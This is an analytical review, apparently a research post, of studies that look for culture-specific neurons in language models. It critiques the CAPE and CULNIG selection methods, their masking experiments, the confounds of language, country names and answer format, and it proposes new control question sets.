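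They also report that no pure neuron belonged to all six cultures, and they take this as evidence that cultural representations are highly specific. But the method could hardly have found such a neuron, because it keeps only neurons with low entropy. A neuron on all six lists must pass the activation threshold for every culture. With a threshold of 0.5, its entropy would be at least 1.73, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six cultures, so it would be among the least selective neurons in the model. CAPE's design therefore excludes the culture-general neurons that CULNIG is meant to identify.

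### Why "pure" doesn't mean cultural

The main problem is that MUREL doesn't vary culture and language separately. The paper pairs each culture with one language, and the texts appear to be in that language. One example is the survey statement "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" (family is important in my life). A neuron that fires more on the German part than on the Russian part could be responding to German customs or to German words. The masking test has the same limitation. If masking the German neurons makes German text harder to predict but doesn't affect Russian text, the neurons are specific to German text, but it isn't clear which aspect of the text matters.

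Subtracting the language neurons does not fully solve this, because LAPE identifies only those below a sharp cutoff. A neuron in the lowest 0.9 percent by CAPE and the lowest 1.1 percent by LAPE counts as purely cultural, even though it is almost as selective for language as for culture. And the subtraction removes only the neurons for the language paired with each culture, so a neuron on both the Danish culture list and the German language list can still count as purely cultural.

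Genre is another confound. Wikipedia is encyclopedic prose, and much of MUREL is very different. A neuron that fires on informal German but rarely on encyclopedia articles will appear on the MUREL list but not the Wikipedia list. The mix of genres also seems to differ between cultures. The sources include classical Chinese poems, German fairy tales and Swiss German dialect. The table shows how the method would probably treat some invented neurons.

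| What the neuron fires on | On the language list? | On the culture list? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly any German text | Yes | Yes | Language and culture |
| Informal German, but not encyclopedic German | No | Yes | Pure German culture |
| Classical Chinese verse | No | Yes | Pure Chinese culture |
| Mentions of German food, in any language | No | No | None |

The last row is the most worrying for a study of cultural knowledge. Nearly every token of a German text is German, so a neuron for the German language can fire on half of them. But cultural content isn't present in every token, as Yamamoto and colleagues argue. Suppose a neuron fires only where a text mentions German food, which is 2 percent of the tokens in the German part of MUREL. The neuron would be very selective and might well matter for BLEnD questions about food, but a threshold anywhere near 50 percent would exclude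 it.

Perplexity doesn't separate these cases either. A neuron that helps the model spell dialect words or continue a line of verse lowers perplexity on such text, whether or not the model has any knowledge of the people who speak the dialect. Even the survey statements don't clearly represent knowledge, because Namazifard and Galke turned each possible response into a separate statement. The corpus may therefore contain both the claim that family is important and the claim that it is unimportant, and predicting both doesn't require knowledge of which one most Germans would choose. Namazifard and Galke acknowledge that future work should test the neurons on more than perplexity.

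### A replication that mostly failed

Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma-3-12B, working from the code Namazifard and Galke released. The table gives the number of neurons they found. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

| | Danish | German | English | Persian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language neurons (LAPE) | 914 | 1,087 | 773 | 1,115 | 1,157 | 2,440 |
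| Culture neurons (CAPE) | 412 | 477 | 1,059 | 718 | 810 | 3,897 |
| Pure culture neurons | 60 | 80 | 644 | 264 | 221 | 2,462 |
| Share that is pure | 15% | 17% | 61% | 37% | 27% | 63% |

For Danish and German, the subtraction removed nearly everything. Yamamoto and colleagues take this to mean that most of the supposed culture neurons are language neurons, but the evidence for that is much stronger for some cultures than for others. Across all six, about 51 percent of the neurons were pure, close to the original 56.7 percent, but two thirds of the pure neurons were Chinese. An average share can therefore look adequate even when the method isolates only 60 neurons for one of the cultures.

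The masking results are stronger evidence against CAPE. Masking the language neurons, or the full set of culture neurons, raised perplexity most on matching text, as in the original study. Masking the pure neurons had little effect on perplexity. This is unsurprising for Danish, whose 60 pure neurons are a tiny fraction of the model, but harder to explain for Chinese, which has 2,462.

Yamamoto and colleagues then tested the masked model on BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd, using questions about the countries that MUREL also covers. Scores did not change noticeably when any of the three sets of neurons was masked. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest this is because all the questions were in English. Masking had the least effect on English text, so if the neurons mainly support other languages, masking them would hardly affect answers to English questions about China. CULNIG selects 2,667 neurons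 for China in the same model, about as many as the pure Chinese set, but masking those does lower accuracy on questions about China.

This comparison favours CULNIG, which selects its neurons on BLEnD questions in the same format as part of the test. A fairer comparison would also measure perplexity on MUREL with the CULNIG neurons masked. But if a method finds cultural knowledge, masking the neurons it selects should have some effect on questions about culture in any language.

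There are three known differences between the studies:

- Namazifard and Galke used the base version of Gemma-3-12B, which has been trained only to predict text. Yamamoto and colleagues used the version with further training to follow instructions.
- The length of the text passages that they fed to the model may have differed, along with other settings.
- The original study measured only perplexity, while the replication also measured accuracy on questions.

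The choice of metric can't explain the whole disagreement, because the pure neurons had little effect on perplexity too. The remaining possible explanations are the model version and the settings. Both versions have the same architecture, and it would be a little surprising, though possible, if instruction training erased such a large effect. Running both versions through the same code would be an easy way to find out. The layers reported to contain the neurons also differ between the studies, and Yamamoto and colleagues leave this discrepancy for future work.

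In December 2025, the same two researchers published a revised version under the same title (Namazifard and Galke Poech, 2025). Its abstract says that culture neurons can be modulated "largely independently" of language neurons, where the original said "independently". It still claims that different cultures have distinct populations of neurons, and it doesn't mention the replication.

### Varying language and culture separately

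A better design is to ask models about each culture in more than one language. Ying and colleagues did this with BLEnD's short-answer questions, for example by asking about Chinese and American preschools in both Chinese and English. On average across eight models, answers about China scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and answers about Indonesia scored 15.7 points higher in Indonesian, but answers about Iran scored about one point lower in Persian. Ying and colleagues call the advantage of a matching language "Cultural-Linguistic Synergy".

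Ying and colleagues then looked for a counterpart in the neurons of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each question, they took the five most active neurons in each layer during the model's response and calculated what share of these were missing when they asked the same question in English. For Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Korean, this share was higher in Llama-3-8B when the question was about the matching culture than when it was about the US. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was higher for Chinese and Korean but lower for Persian. Spanish didn't fit the pattern, which they attribute to its similarity to English.

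This is evidence that language and culture interact, because the comparison holds the language fixed and changes only the country. But the method selects neurons by their activation during the model's own response. An answer in Chinese about a Chinese school may contain different words from an answer in Chinese about an American one, and different words activate different neurons. The higher share could just as easily result from the better answers as cause them. Ying and colleagues masked the most active neurons when choosing how many to count, but only on questions in English about the US, so this doesn't test the neurons they associate with other languages.

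### Twenty-five cultures, all in English

The alternative is to keep every question in one language. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, using models that take both an image and a question. They used CVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about pictures from 39 combinations of country and language, with all questions and options translated into English. They pooled the combinations within India, within Indonesia and across the Spanish-speaking countries, which left 25 cultures. They used about half of the questions (5,178) to select neurons and the other half to test them.

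They recorded MLP activations only on questions that the model answered correctly, so the answers do play some part, but only in deciding which questions count. With $P_c$ as a neuron's activation probability for culture $c$, they compared five selectors, each of which picked about 1 percent of the neurons:

- Random selection, as a baseline.
- Activation probability (LAP), which picks the neurons with the highest $P_c$, however often they fire for other cultures.
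- Entropy, a version of LAPE across cultures.
- Mean activation difference (MAD), which is the distance between $P_c$ and the neuron's average over all cultures. It also picks neurons that fire unusually rarely for a culture.
- Contrastive Activation Margin (ConAct), their own method, which is the gap between the culture with the highest probability and the runner-up.

ConAct assigns a neuron only to its top culture:

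$$s(c) = P_{(1)} - P_{(2)}$$

Suppose one neuron fires on 50 percent of tokens for Norway, 48 percent for Ireland and 10 percent for each of the other 23 cultures. Its MAD score for Norway is 0.37, but its ConAct score is only 0.02. A second neuron fires on 30 percent of tokens for Norway and 10 percent for every other culture, so it scores 0.19 by MAD and 0.20 by ConAct. MAD ranks the first neuron higher, while ConAct ranks the second higher. ConAct is therefore better for finding neurons specific to one culture, but it tends to miss knowledge that neighbouring cultures share.

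To test a selector, Zhao and colleagues masked the neurons for one culture and measured the change in accuracy on that culture and on all the others. The difference is the self–cross gap:

$$\text{gap}_c = \Delta_{c \to c} - \operatorname{mean}_{c' \neq c}\, \Delta_{c \to c'}$$

Here $\Delta_{c \to c'}$ is the change in accuracy on culture $c'$ after masking the neurons for culture $c$. A large negative gap means masking hurts the target culture much more than the rest. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

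| Selector | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pangea-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | −0.08 | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| Entropy | −0.05 | −0.38 | +0.01 |
| Mean activation difference | −3.33 | −2.86 | −0.93 |
| ConAct | −4.88 | −3.61 | −0.76 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking the ConAct neurons lowered accuracy by 5.52 points on the target culture and by 0.64 points on the others. This is the best evidence so far that selection by activation can find neurons that matter more for one culture than for others, even when the language is always English. The effect is moderate, though, and it nearly disappears in LLaVA. The two models with clear effects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea, are also related, since Pangea's language component comes from the predecessor of Qwen2.5.

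Entropy selection in LLaVA shows why the gap is necessary. Masking the selected neurons lowered accuracy on the target culture by 4.43 points, the largest such drop of any selector in that model, but it also lowered accuracy on the other cultures by 4.44 points. The neurons are useful for answering questions about pictures in general and are not specific to any culture. A researcher who tested only the target culture would probably conclude that the method had found that culture's neurons.

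Entropy probably does so much worse here than it did for languages for two reasons. First, with every question in English, activation barely differs between cultures. The average neuron's activation probability had a standard deviation of only 0.015 to 0.020 across the 25 cultures. A neuron that fires on 30 percent of tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.015, has an entropy of 3.218 out of a possible 3.219. Ranking neurons by such small differences can't be very informative. Second, Zhao and colleagues changed the procedure. They collected a pool of low-entropy neurons and then chose those that fired most often for each culture, which may have brought back neurons that fire often for every culture.

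The results for single cultures are less reliable than the averages. Many of the test sets have only 100 to 200 questions, so one changed answer can move accuracy by a point. When Zhao and colleagues split India by language, masking the neurons for the Marathi pictures raised accuracy on those pictures by 4 points. Among the Spanish-speaking countries, masking each country's own neurons lowered accuracy by 6.8 points for Mexico and 5.1 points for Chile.

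Using English throughout also doesn't remove every trace of language. One of the Marathi questions shows a picture of tilgul, a sweet made of sesame and jaggery, and asks on which occasion people usually eat it. The options are four Indian festivals, whose names remain Indian words in an English sentence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picks the right one, Makar Sankranti, and still does with random neurons masked, but it switches to a wrong festival when the ConAct neurons are masked. Those neurons might connect the sweet to the festival, which would be cultural knowledge. They might also help the model recognize the sweet in the picture or read an unfamiliar name.

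## Controls for country names, answer format and general recall

A neuron can have a high attribution score on the snack question without having anything to do with British food. The score reflects anything the neuron does to raise the probability of the right answer, including helping the model read the country's name or follow the answer format. A neuron that helps the model recall the answer might do the same for facts of any kind.

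The country's name is especially important in BLEnD. When Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) created the benchmark, they discarded questions that could apply to only one country, and the versions of each remaining question differ only in the country named. The wrong options come from other countries, so a model that failed to process the name could do little better than guess. Neurons that help process the name should therefore get high attribution scores.

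### How CULNIG selects culture-general neurons

In CULNIG, culture-general neurons are those that score high on cultural questions pooled over all countries. To find them, Yamamoto and colleagues split BLEnD by topic, using questions about food, work life and sport to select neurons and keeping those about education, family and holidays for testing. They also use two sets of control prompts. The table gives one item of each kind, with the reading passage paraphrased and its country names filled in.

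| Prompts | Example | Options |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | "What is a common snack for preschool kids in the UK?", followed by instructions to reply with one letter | Cookie, egg, fruit, jelly |
| BLEnD without the question | The instructions only | Cookie, egg, fruit, jelly |
| CountryRC | Matthew applies for internships in the UK and Japan, but only the company in the UK responds, and he works there over the summer. Which country did he go to? | Four countries |

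CountryRC is a reading test written by ChatGPT. It has 50 passages with placeholders for the country names. Thirty name a single country, and the other 20 add another country as a distraction. The answer is always a country in the passage, so the task requires finding and copying a name but no knowledge of the country. Half of the passages are used to select neurons and half to test the masked model.

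The selection has three steps:

1. Score every neuron on the BLEnD questions and subtract its score on the same prompts without the question.
2. Keep the top 1 percent of MLP neurons and the top 0.2 percent of attention neurons.
3. Discard any neuron that is in the top 1 percent on CountryRC.

For neurons specific to one country, the method applies the same controls to that country's questions and adds a filter that compares each neuron's scores across countries.

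The cutoffs were chosen by masking more and more neurons in Gemma-3-12B. Raising the MLP cutoff from 1 to 3 percent lowered accuracy by only another 2.6 points on BLEnD, but by 5.9 points on CommonsenseQA and 7.5 on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The extra neurons therefore don't seem particularly cultural. This is a sensible way to set a cutoff, but it uses the same benchmarks on which Gemma-3-12B is later evaluated. The other five models provide a fairer test because they reuse Gemma's cutoffs.

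### Removing one control at a time

To find out what CountryRC contributes, Yamamoto and colleagues skipped the last step, masked the resulting neurons, and tested the models on the unused passages. All six models had scored 100 percent before masking. The second column below is calculated from the cutoffs, the size of each model and the number of neurons in the final selection.

| Model | Neurons that CountryRC removes | Reading accuracy with the filter | Reading accuracy without it |
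|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | About 70 (0.9% of candidates) | 100% | 99.75% |
| Gemma-3-27B | About 75 (0.5%) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | About 200 (2.6%) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 710 (14%) | 96% | 0% |
| phi-4 | About 335 (4.3%) | 100% | 0.13% |
| Falcon3-10B | About 345 (3.6%) | 99.62% | 98.25% |

The filter clearly matters in Llama and phi-4. Sparing fewer than one in twenty of the candidate neurons takes phi-4 from failing every passage to getting them all right. Yamamoto and colleagues take this as confirmation that CountryRC removes superficial neurons, which respond to a country's name and not to cultural content.

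But an accuracy of zero is too low for that explanation. A model that could no longer identify which country the passage named would still choose one of the four options and be right about a quarter of the time. The zero score suggests that the masked models either stopped giving usable answers or systematically chose wrong ones. The discarded neurons therefore probably include some that the model needs to answer multiple-choice questions at all. It's good to discard those too, but the result doesn't show that they process country names.

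In the Gemma and Qwen models, the test can't show whether the filter helped, because accuracy is almost perfect either way. The test is also easy, because when a passage names only one country, the model just has to copy it. But to answer a BLEnD question, the model has to use the name to look something up. A neuron that responds to "UK" by adding general information about Britain to the running vector could matter a great deal for the lookup but very little for copying, so the filter could fail to remove it.

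Yamamoto and colleagues tested the no-question control only on Gemma-3-12B. The table shows accuracy after masking the neurons that CULNIG selects with and without that control.

| | No masking | With the control | Without the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons masked | 0 | 8,087 | 6,494 |
| BLEnD | 64.22 | 37.93 | 39.65 |
| CulturalBench | 78.08 | 62.00 | 61.57 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.71 | 75.10 | 70.13 |
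| QNLI | 75.37 | 72.77 | 67.49 |

The control makes little difference to the damage on cultural questions, but it halves the loss on CommonsenseQA and cuts the loss on QNLI by two thirds. Without it, CULNIG selects fewer neurons, yet disabling them does more general harm, so the control filters out neurons with broader uses.

The cutoffs admit about 8,160 candidate neurons in Gemma-3-12B. CountryRC removes about 1,670 of them without the no-question control, but only about 70 with it. The two controls thus remove many of the same neurons, probably because both involve choosing a letter from a list. The same comparison would be useful for Llama-3.1-8B, where CountryRC removes ten times as many neurons even with the no-question control.

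### What the no-question prompts subtract

Subtracting the no-question score should cancel the contribution of neurons that only help with the answer format. Some of that contribution remains, however, because CULNIG weights each prompt by the model's confidence in the right answer, and that confidence is much lower without the question.

Suppose a neuron raises the total probability of the four answer letters by 0.05, both with and without the question in the prompt. With the question, the model puts 65 percent of that probability on the right letter. The neuron scores 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.0325, and multiplying by the model's confidence of 0.65 gives 0.021. Without the question, the model guesses, so both factors of 0.65 become 0.25, giving 0.003. Subtracting this from the first score leaves 0.018, or 85 percent of the original, even though the neuron has nothing to do with culture. CountryRC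 may catch some of these neurons, since it is also a multiple-choice test.

The control can also subtract too much, because a model that sees only the answer options may still recall facts about them. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave four models only the options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than always choosing the most common answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated this with newer models and examined their written reasoning. Some of it relied on shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but the models also recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, and guessed the missing question. On ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-5 reached 56 percent from the options alone.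 When models guessed a question and then answered correctly, the guess matched the original in 83 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent when they answered incorrectly.

A prompt without the question can still draw on knowledge, and CULNIG subtracts the scores of the neurons that supply it. This is probably less of a problem for BLEnD than for science exams. The answer options cookie, egg, fruit and jelly might well suggest a question about snacks, but they don't show which country it is about. A model that falls back on American or British habits would still do better on questions about those two countries, and the control would remove more of its knowledge about them than about Ethiopia.

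Models also differ in how much they can get from the answer options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed the question text from 400 legal items and found a gap of 18 percentage points between GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet. The same control may therefore subtract different things in different models.

A more basic limitation is that deleting the question removes all the processing it triggers, including reading it, searching for an answer and comparing the options with it. A neuron that helps the model answer any factual question would contribute very little once the question is deleted, so it would pass this control. CountryRC includes questions, but the model can answer them from the passage without recalling anything.

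Deleting only the country would be a tighter control. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) already uses a language model to remove the country or region from BLEnD questions, leaving the rest unchanged. The snack question would become "What is a common snack for preschool kids?" Subtracting the scores on such prompts would cancel much more of the contribution from reading and answering a question about snacks.

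When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated their selection with NormAd, a benchmark of stories about etiquette, their control kept each story and left the country blank. This selected 7,989 neurons, of which only 1,347 were among the 8,087 selected with BLEnD. But they changed the benchmark and the control together, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the control.

### Names and wording

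Researchers who look for culture in a model's writing have the same problem with names. Feng, Liu and colleagues (*Beyond Surface Cues*, 2026) had 12 models write stories and news reports in English, French and Chinese about people in 18 occupations. They used another model to extract cultural markers, such as Thanksgiving, croissants and the abacus, and rate how relevant each was to the three cultural settings. In all three languages, the markers scored highest for the setting that matched the language, which looks like evidence that the models adapt to a culture.

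They then trained a classifier to identify which language a marker had originally appeared in. Guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

| Version of the marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names replaced by a common token | 55.8% |

About two thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing came from wording and names. The remaining third is still well above chance, so something else contributed. Replacing names may also remove some real cultural content, because names can be part of a culture (Shakespeare is one of the markers). The results show how easily names can be mistaken for cultural content, but they come from isolated phrases in 6.6 percent of the models' stories and news reports, so they don't show how large the problem is for neurons.

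Deleting obvious cues from a text can leave others in place. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a text's main character was male or female, then deleted names and explicitly gendered words. Performance fell sharply in English and Chinese but hardly at all in French, where the grammar still marks gender. Similarly, deleting "the UK" from a BLEnD question doesn't remove every clue to the country if one of the options is a dish or festival from a particular place.

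Some neurons may also both respond to country names and carry cultural knowledge. Zou, Jiao and Hu argue in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that individual neurons often mix cultural knowledge with surface wording. CountryRC can only keep or discard a whole neuron, so discarding a mixed neuron loses some of the knowledge, and keeping it leaves some of the response to names in the set.

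### Discounting neurons that many questions share

CULNIG's controls require the researcher to anticipate each confound and write prompts for it. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, instead discount any neuron that keeps turning up. They were looking for the neurons behind individual exam questions in Llama-2-7B. For each question, they computed integrated gradients and listed the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then multiplied each neuron's score by

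$$\log \frac{N}{c_k + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $c_k$ is the number of lists that include neuron $k$. Search engines use a similar formula to give less weight to common words. With the 552 questions in their set of school subjects, a neuron on five lists gets a weight of 4.5, and a neuron on every list gets practically zero. They also removed every neuron that appeared on more than 30 percent of the lists.

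Chen and colleagues seem to have removed the right neurons. When they converted some of these neurons' output vectors into words, they got option letters, punctuation, months, and words such as "and". To test the remaining neurons, they masked the ones identified for one question and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, both for that question and for unrelated questions. The ratio of the first change to the second was 1.1 without the discount, 1.8 with it, and 5.6 after they also removed the common neurons.

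This discount works well for finding what is distinctive about one question, but CULNIG couldn't adopt it unchanged. Culture-general neurons are supposed to recur across cultural questions, so a discount based only on BLEnD would tend to remove them. It would also do little to remove neurons that respond to country names. If the questions are spread evenly over BLEnD's 16 places, a neuron that responds to "UK" should appear on about 6 percent of the lists and would keep a weight of about 2.8. A better version for CULNIG would count how often each neuron appears on lists for questions unrelated to culture.

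Even after these adjustments, the neurons for different school subjects overlapped by 35 to 49 percent, with the largest overlap between biology and geography. For different languages, the overlap was only 2 to 13 percent. Chen and colleagues infer that single neurons store concepts from several subjects. But some of the shared neurons may help the model recall facts on any subject. If Gemma-3-12B has such neurons, CULNIG could easily misclassify them as cultural.

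### The missing test of factual recall

None of Yamamoto and colleagues' comparison tests would reveal this mistake. CountryRC, QNLI and MRPC (in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing) all supply the necessary information in the prompt. CommonsenseQA does require recall, but mostly of very common knowledge, and some of its questions are cultural anyway, such as one about the island country where ferrets are popular. A neuron that helps the model recall facts about countries in general, such as their mountains and currencies, would therefore be mistaken for a culture-general neuron, as would one that helps it recall uncommon facts about anything.

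Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, give some reason to take both possibilities seriously. They looked for neurons in two Llama-2 models that respond to a type of fact, such as which country a landmark is in or where a company has its headquarters. They selected 3,000 neurons for each of 12 types, masked them, and tested the model on facts about landmarks or companies that they hadn't used in the selection. In the 13-billion-parameter model, masking the neurons for landmarks and countries reduced accuracy on that type of question to zero and greatly reduced it on several other types that involve location. A model can evidently have neurons that matter for many facts about places but aren't tied to customs or everyday life.

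Facts that the models still recalled after masking also tended to be more frequent in a large sample of web text and other documents. The difference was statistically significant in the larger model (p = 0.03) but not in the smaller one (p = 0.11). BLEnD topics such as what British preschoolers eat are presumably much rarer than the common knowledge in CommonsenseQA. Masking neurons that support both equally could therefore reduce accuracy more on BLEnD, because the model has learned those facts less well.

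Two new sets of questions would test these explanations, both in BLEnD's format:

| Questions | Names a country | Needs recall of uncommon facts | About everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CountryRC | Yes | No | No |
| CommonsenseQA | Rarely | Mostly no | Often |
| New: other facts about countries | Yes | Yes | No |
| New: other uncommon facts | No | Yes | No |

A question in the set about countries might ask for the highest mountain in the UK, with Ben Nevis, Damavand, Hallasan and Pico de Orizaba as the options. As in BLEnD, each wrong option is the right answer for another country. A question in the other set might ask which moon orbits Neptune, with moons of other planets as the wrong options. Both sets would have to match BLEnD on the model's accuracy and confidence before masking and, as far as possible, on how often the facts appear in training data. Otherwise,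 a smaller drop after masking might only mean that the new questions were easier.

The next step would be to mask the culture-general neurons that CULNIG found. In Gemma-3-12B, doing so lowers the BLEnD score by 26 points. If accuracy falls by about as much on the mountain questions but not on the moon questions, the neurons support recall of facts about countries, and "cultural" is too narrow a description. If accuracy falls by about as much on all three sets, the neurons support recall in general. Only a much larger drop on BLEnD than on either new set would show that they are specifically cultural. The result will probably be somewhere in between, which would still give an estimate of how much of the 26-point drop is due to culture.

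The researcher could also split each new question set in half, subtracting each neuron's score on one half during selection and keeping the other half for testing. Yamamoto and colleagues have released their code, and scoring takes a few hours per model, so most of the work would be writing and matching the questions.

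## Does the model need these neurons? The masking tests

CULNIG's controls discard neurons that look irrelevant, but the remaining neurons are still only candidates. To test whether a model depends on them, Yamamoto and colleagues masked them all at once and asked the model new questions.

Masking tests whether a set of neurons is necessary for a task, meaning that the model does worse without it. It can't show whether the set is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour by itself. Researchers usually look for both, as Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* Steering, which changes the neurons' activations to push the model towards an answer, comes closer to testing sufficiency. Masking 8,087 neurons together also tests them only as a set. If accuracy falls by 26 points, some of those neurons must matter, but it could be all of them or a few hundred.

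### Results on the main benchmarks

Yamamoto and colleagues ran the test on six open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They used the four cultural benchmarks, with 10,331 BLEnD items on topics they had not used to select the neurons. For comparison, they used CommonsenseQA, QNLI, MRPC and the unused CountryRC passages. They then masked the same number of random neurons, in ten separate draws.

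The table shows how many points each model lost with its culture-general neurons masked. The figure in brackets, calculated from the paper's results, is the share of the model's above-chance score that it lost. Gemma-3-12B, for example, fell from 64.22 to 37.93 on BLEnD, a loss of 26.3 points. Guessing scores 25, so the model started 39.2 points above chance and lost 67 percent of that margin.

| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
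|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.3 (67%) | 16.1 (30%) | 6.5 (26%) | 5.6 (39%) | 4.6 (8%) | 2.6 (10%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 21.4 (59%) | 11.6 (21%) | 6.5 (25%) | 3.5 (24%) | 1.6 (3%) | 0.6 (1%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.1 (74%) | 19.9 (38%) | 7.8 (33%) | 4.5 (29%) | 6.5 (11%) | gained 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 (80%) | 33.6 (74%) | 10.1 (70%) | 12.4 (87%) | 24.8 (44%) | 15.8 (109%) |
| phi-4 | 28.8 (74%) | 20.6 (39%) | 7.8 (30%) | gained 1.5 | 9.8 (16%) | 3.3 (8%) |
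| Falcon3-10B | 22.5 (68%) | 14.9 (32%) | 6.5 (30%) | gained 1.2 | 7.9 (13%) | 4.3 (17%) |

In every model except Llama, masking the culture-general neurons lowers scores far more on BLEnD than on CommonsenseQA. Masking random neurons has much less effect, lowering Gemma-3-12B's BLEnD score only to 63.57 on average. This is strong evidence that the culture-general set contains neurons the models need for BLEnD, including on topics that weren't used to find them.

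The evidence that other abilities survive is a bit weaker than the paper suggests. Its abstract describes performance on general benchmarks as "largely unaffected", and the conference poster by Yamamoto and colleagues calls the effects "negligible". But the loss on CommonsenseQA is statistically significant in five of the six models. The test requires the loss to exceed both the average loss from the ten random draws and the loss from one randomly chosen draw. By the same test, 19 of the 22 losses on cultural benchmarks are significant.

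In Llama-3.1-8B, the mask is not selective. CommonsenseQA falls from 76.74 to 51.97, nearly as many points as BLEnD, and QNLI falls below chance. The mask covers 0.65 percent of the neurons, compared with 0.72 percent in Gemma-3-12B, so it isn't unusually large. The masked model still gets 96 percent of the CountryRC passages right, so it hasn't stopped working altogether. Llama seems more fragile in general, since random masks lower its scores by about 4 points on CommonsenseQA and 9 on QNLI. The cutoffs also came from Gemma, and a stricter one might work better for Llama.

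Another possibility is that the mask includes a few neurons that Llama needs for nearly everything. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that masking a set of "keystone neurons" in this model makes it collapse, while masking random neurons from the same kinds of module does only limited harm. Llama can still do the reading test with its culture-general neurons masked, so that set probably doesn't contain all the keystone neurons. It could contain some, which would be easy to check by comparing the two lists.

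Yamamoto and colleagues report only Llama's scores, not how many of its answers were still usable, so a wrong answer on QNLI could be a wrong judgement or a reply that isn't a 0 or a 1. When Zhao and colleagues masked neurons in vision-language models, they checked that the answers mostly kept to the multiple-choice format.

Measuring accuracy may make the neurons look more selective than they are. Masking can cut a model's confidence in an easy CommonsenseQA answer from 95 to 60 percent without changing the score, while a smaller drop from 45 percent can make a BLEnD answer wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which reflects both drops. Doing the same here would show how much of the gap between BLEnD and CommonsenseQA comes from differences in the models' initial confidence.

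CulturalBench's questions are similar to BLEnD's, but every model except Llama loses about half as large a share of its score on CulturalBench as on BLEnD. Part of the loss on BLEnD may therefore come from its format or choice of countries. The models also scored higher on CulturalBench before masking, so they may know those facts more securely.

WorldValuesBench provides the least convincing evidence of the four benchmarks. The losses are significant in only three models, and phi-4 and Falcon3 improve, from 65.0 to 66.48 and from 58.00 to 59.16. One explanation is that masking pushes a model's answers towards the middle of the scale. On a ten-point scale, an answer of 5 or 6 is never much more than half the maximum distance from the right one, so a model with no information about a country's values could still get a respectable score by answering in the middle. The distribution of the models'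 answers would show whether this happened.

### How many neurons?

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that less than 1 percent of the neurons drive cultural understanding. Their main evidence is that masking more neurons does little further damage to BLEnD scores. In Gemma-3-12B, masking the first 8,087 neurons lowers the score by 26.3 points, and masking the next 7,339 lowers it by only another 1.5.

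But the BLEnD score had little room left to fall. At 37.93, it was 13 points above guessing, and the questions the model still got right were presumably the ones it knew best. The CulturalBench score had further to fall, and masking the additional neurons lowered it by another 4.5 points, compared with 3.1 on CommonsenseQA and 4.1 on QNLI. So these neurons do affect answers to cultural questions, although not selectively. The cutoff helps to preserve other abilities, but it doesn't show that the remaining 99 percent of neurons contribute nothing to cultural answers.

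The cutoff for attention neurons matters much less. Tripling it from 0.2 to 0.6 percent adds 1,565 neurons and lowers the BLEnD score by only 0.4 points.

### Short answers

Yamamoto and colleagues also tested the masked models on BLEnD's short-answer questions, asked in the main language of each place. Masking did much less damage on these questions in every model but Llama. The shares below are calculated with a guessing rate of zero for short answers.

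| Model | Short answers before | Short answers after | Share lost, short answers | Share lost, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.13 | 42.77 | 16% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.71 | 47.00 | 19% | 59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.74 | 36.04 | 25% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.89 | 20.63 | 53% | 80% |
| phi-4 | 47.97 | 35.98 | 25% | 74% |
| Falcon3-10B | 28.36 | 23.41 | 17% | 68% |

Masking random neurons lowered these scores by 0.2 to 4.5 points, so most of the loss still comes from masking the culture-general set. But Gemma-3-12B still produced 84 percent of its previous correct answers without any options to choose from, which is hard to explain if it had lost two thirds of its knowledge of everyday life.

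The question format could explain some of the difference. CULNIG selects its neurons on multiple-choice questions, so it may pick up neurons that help the model choose between options. Those neurons would have to help with something narrower than multiple choice in general, such as deciding which of four plausible snacks belongs to the country in the question, because most models still do well on CountryRC and CommonsenseQA, which are also multiple-choice.

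The lenient scoring of short answers probably matters as well, since one match is enough and the model can name several snacks within its 512-token limit. If the masked model can no longer connect the question to the UK and instead names what small children eat in most places, "fruit" might well match one of the annotators' answers. That kind of general knowledge is little help in the multiple-choice version.

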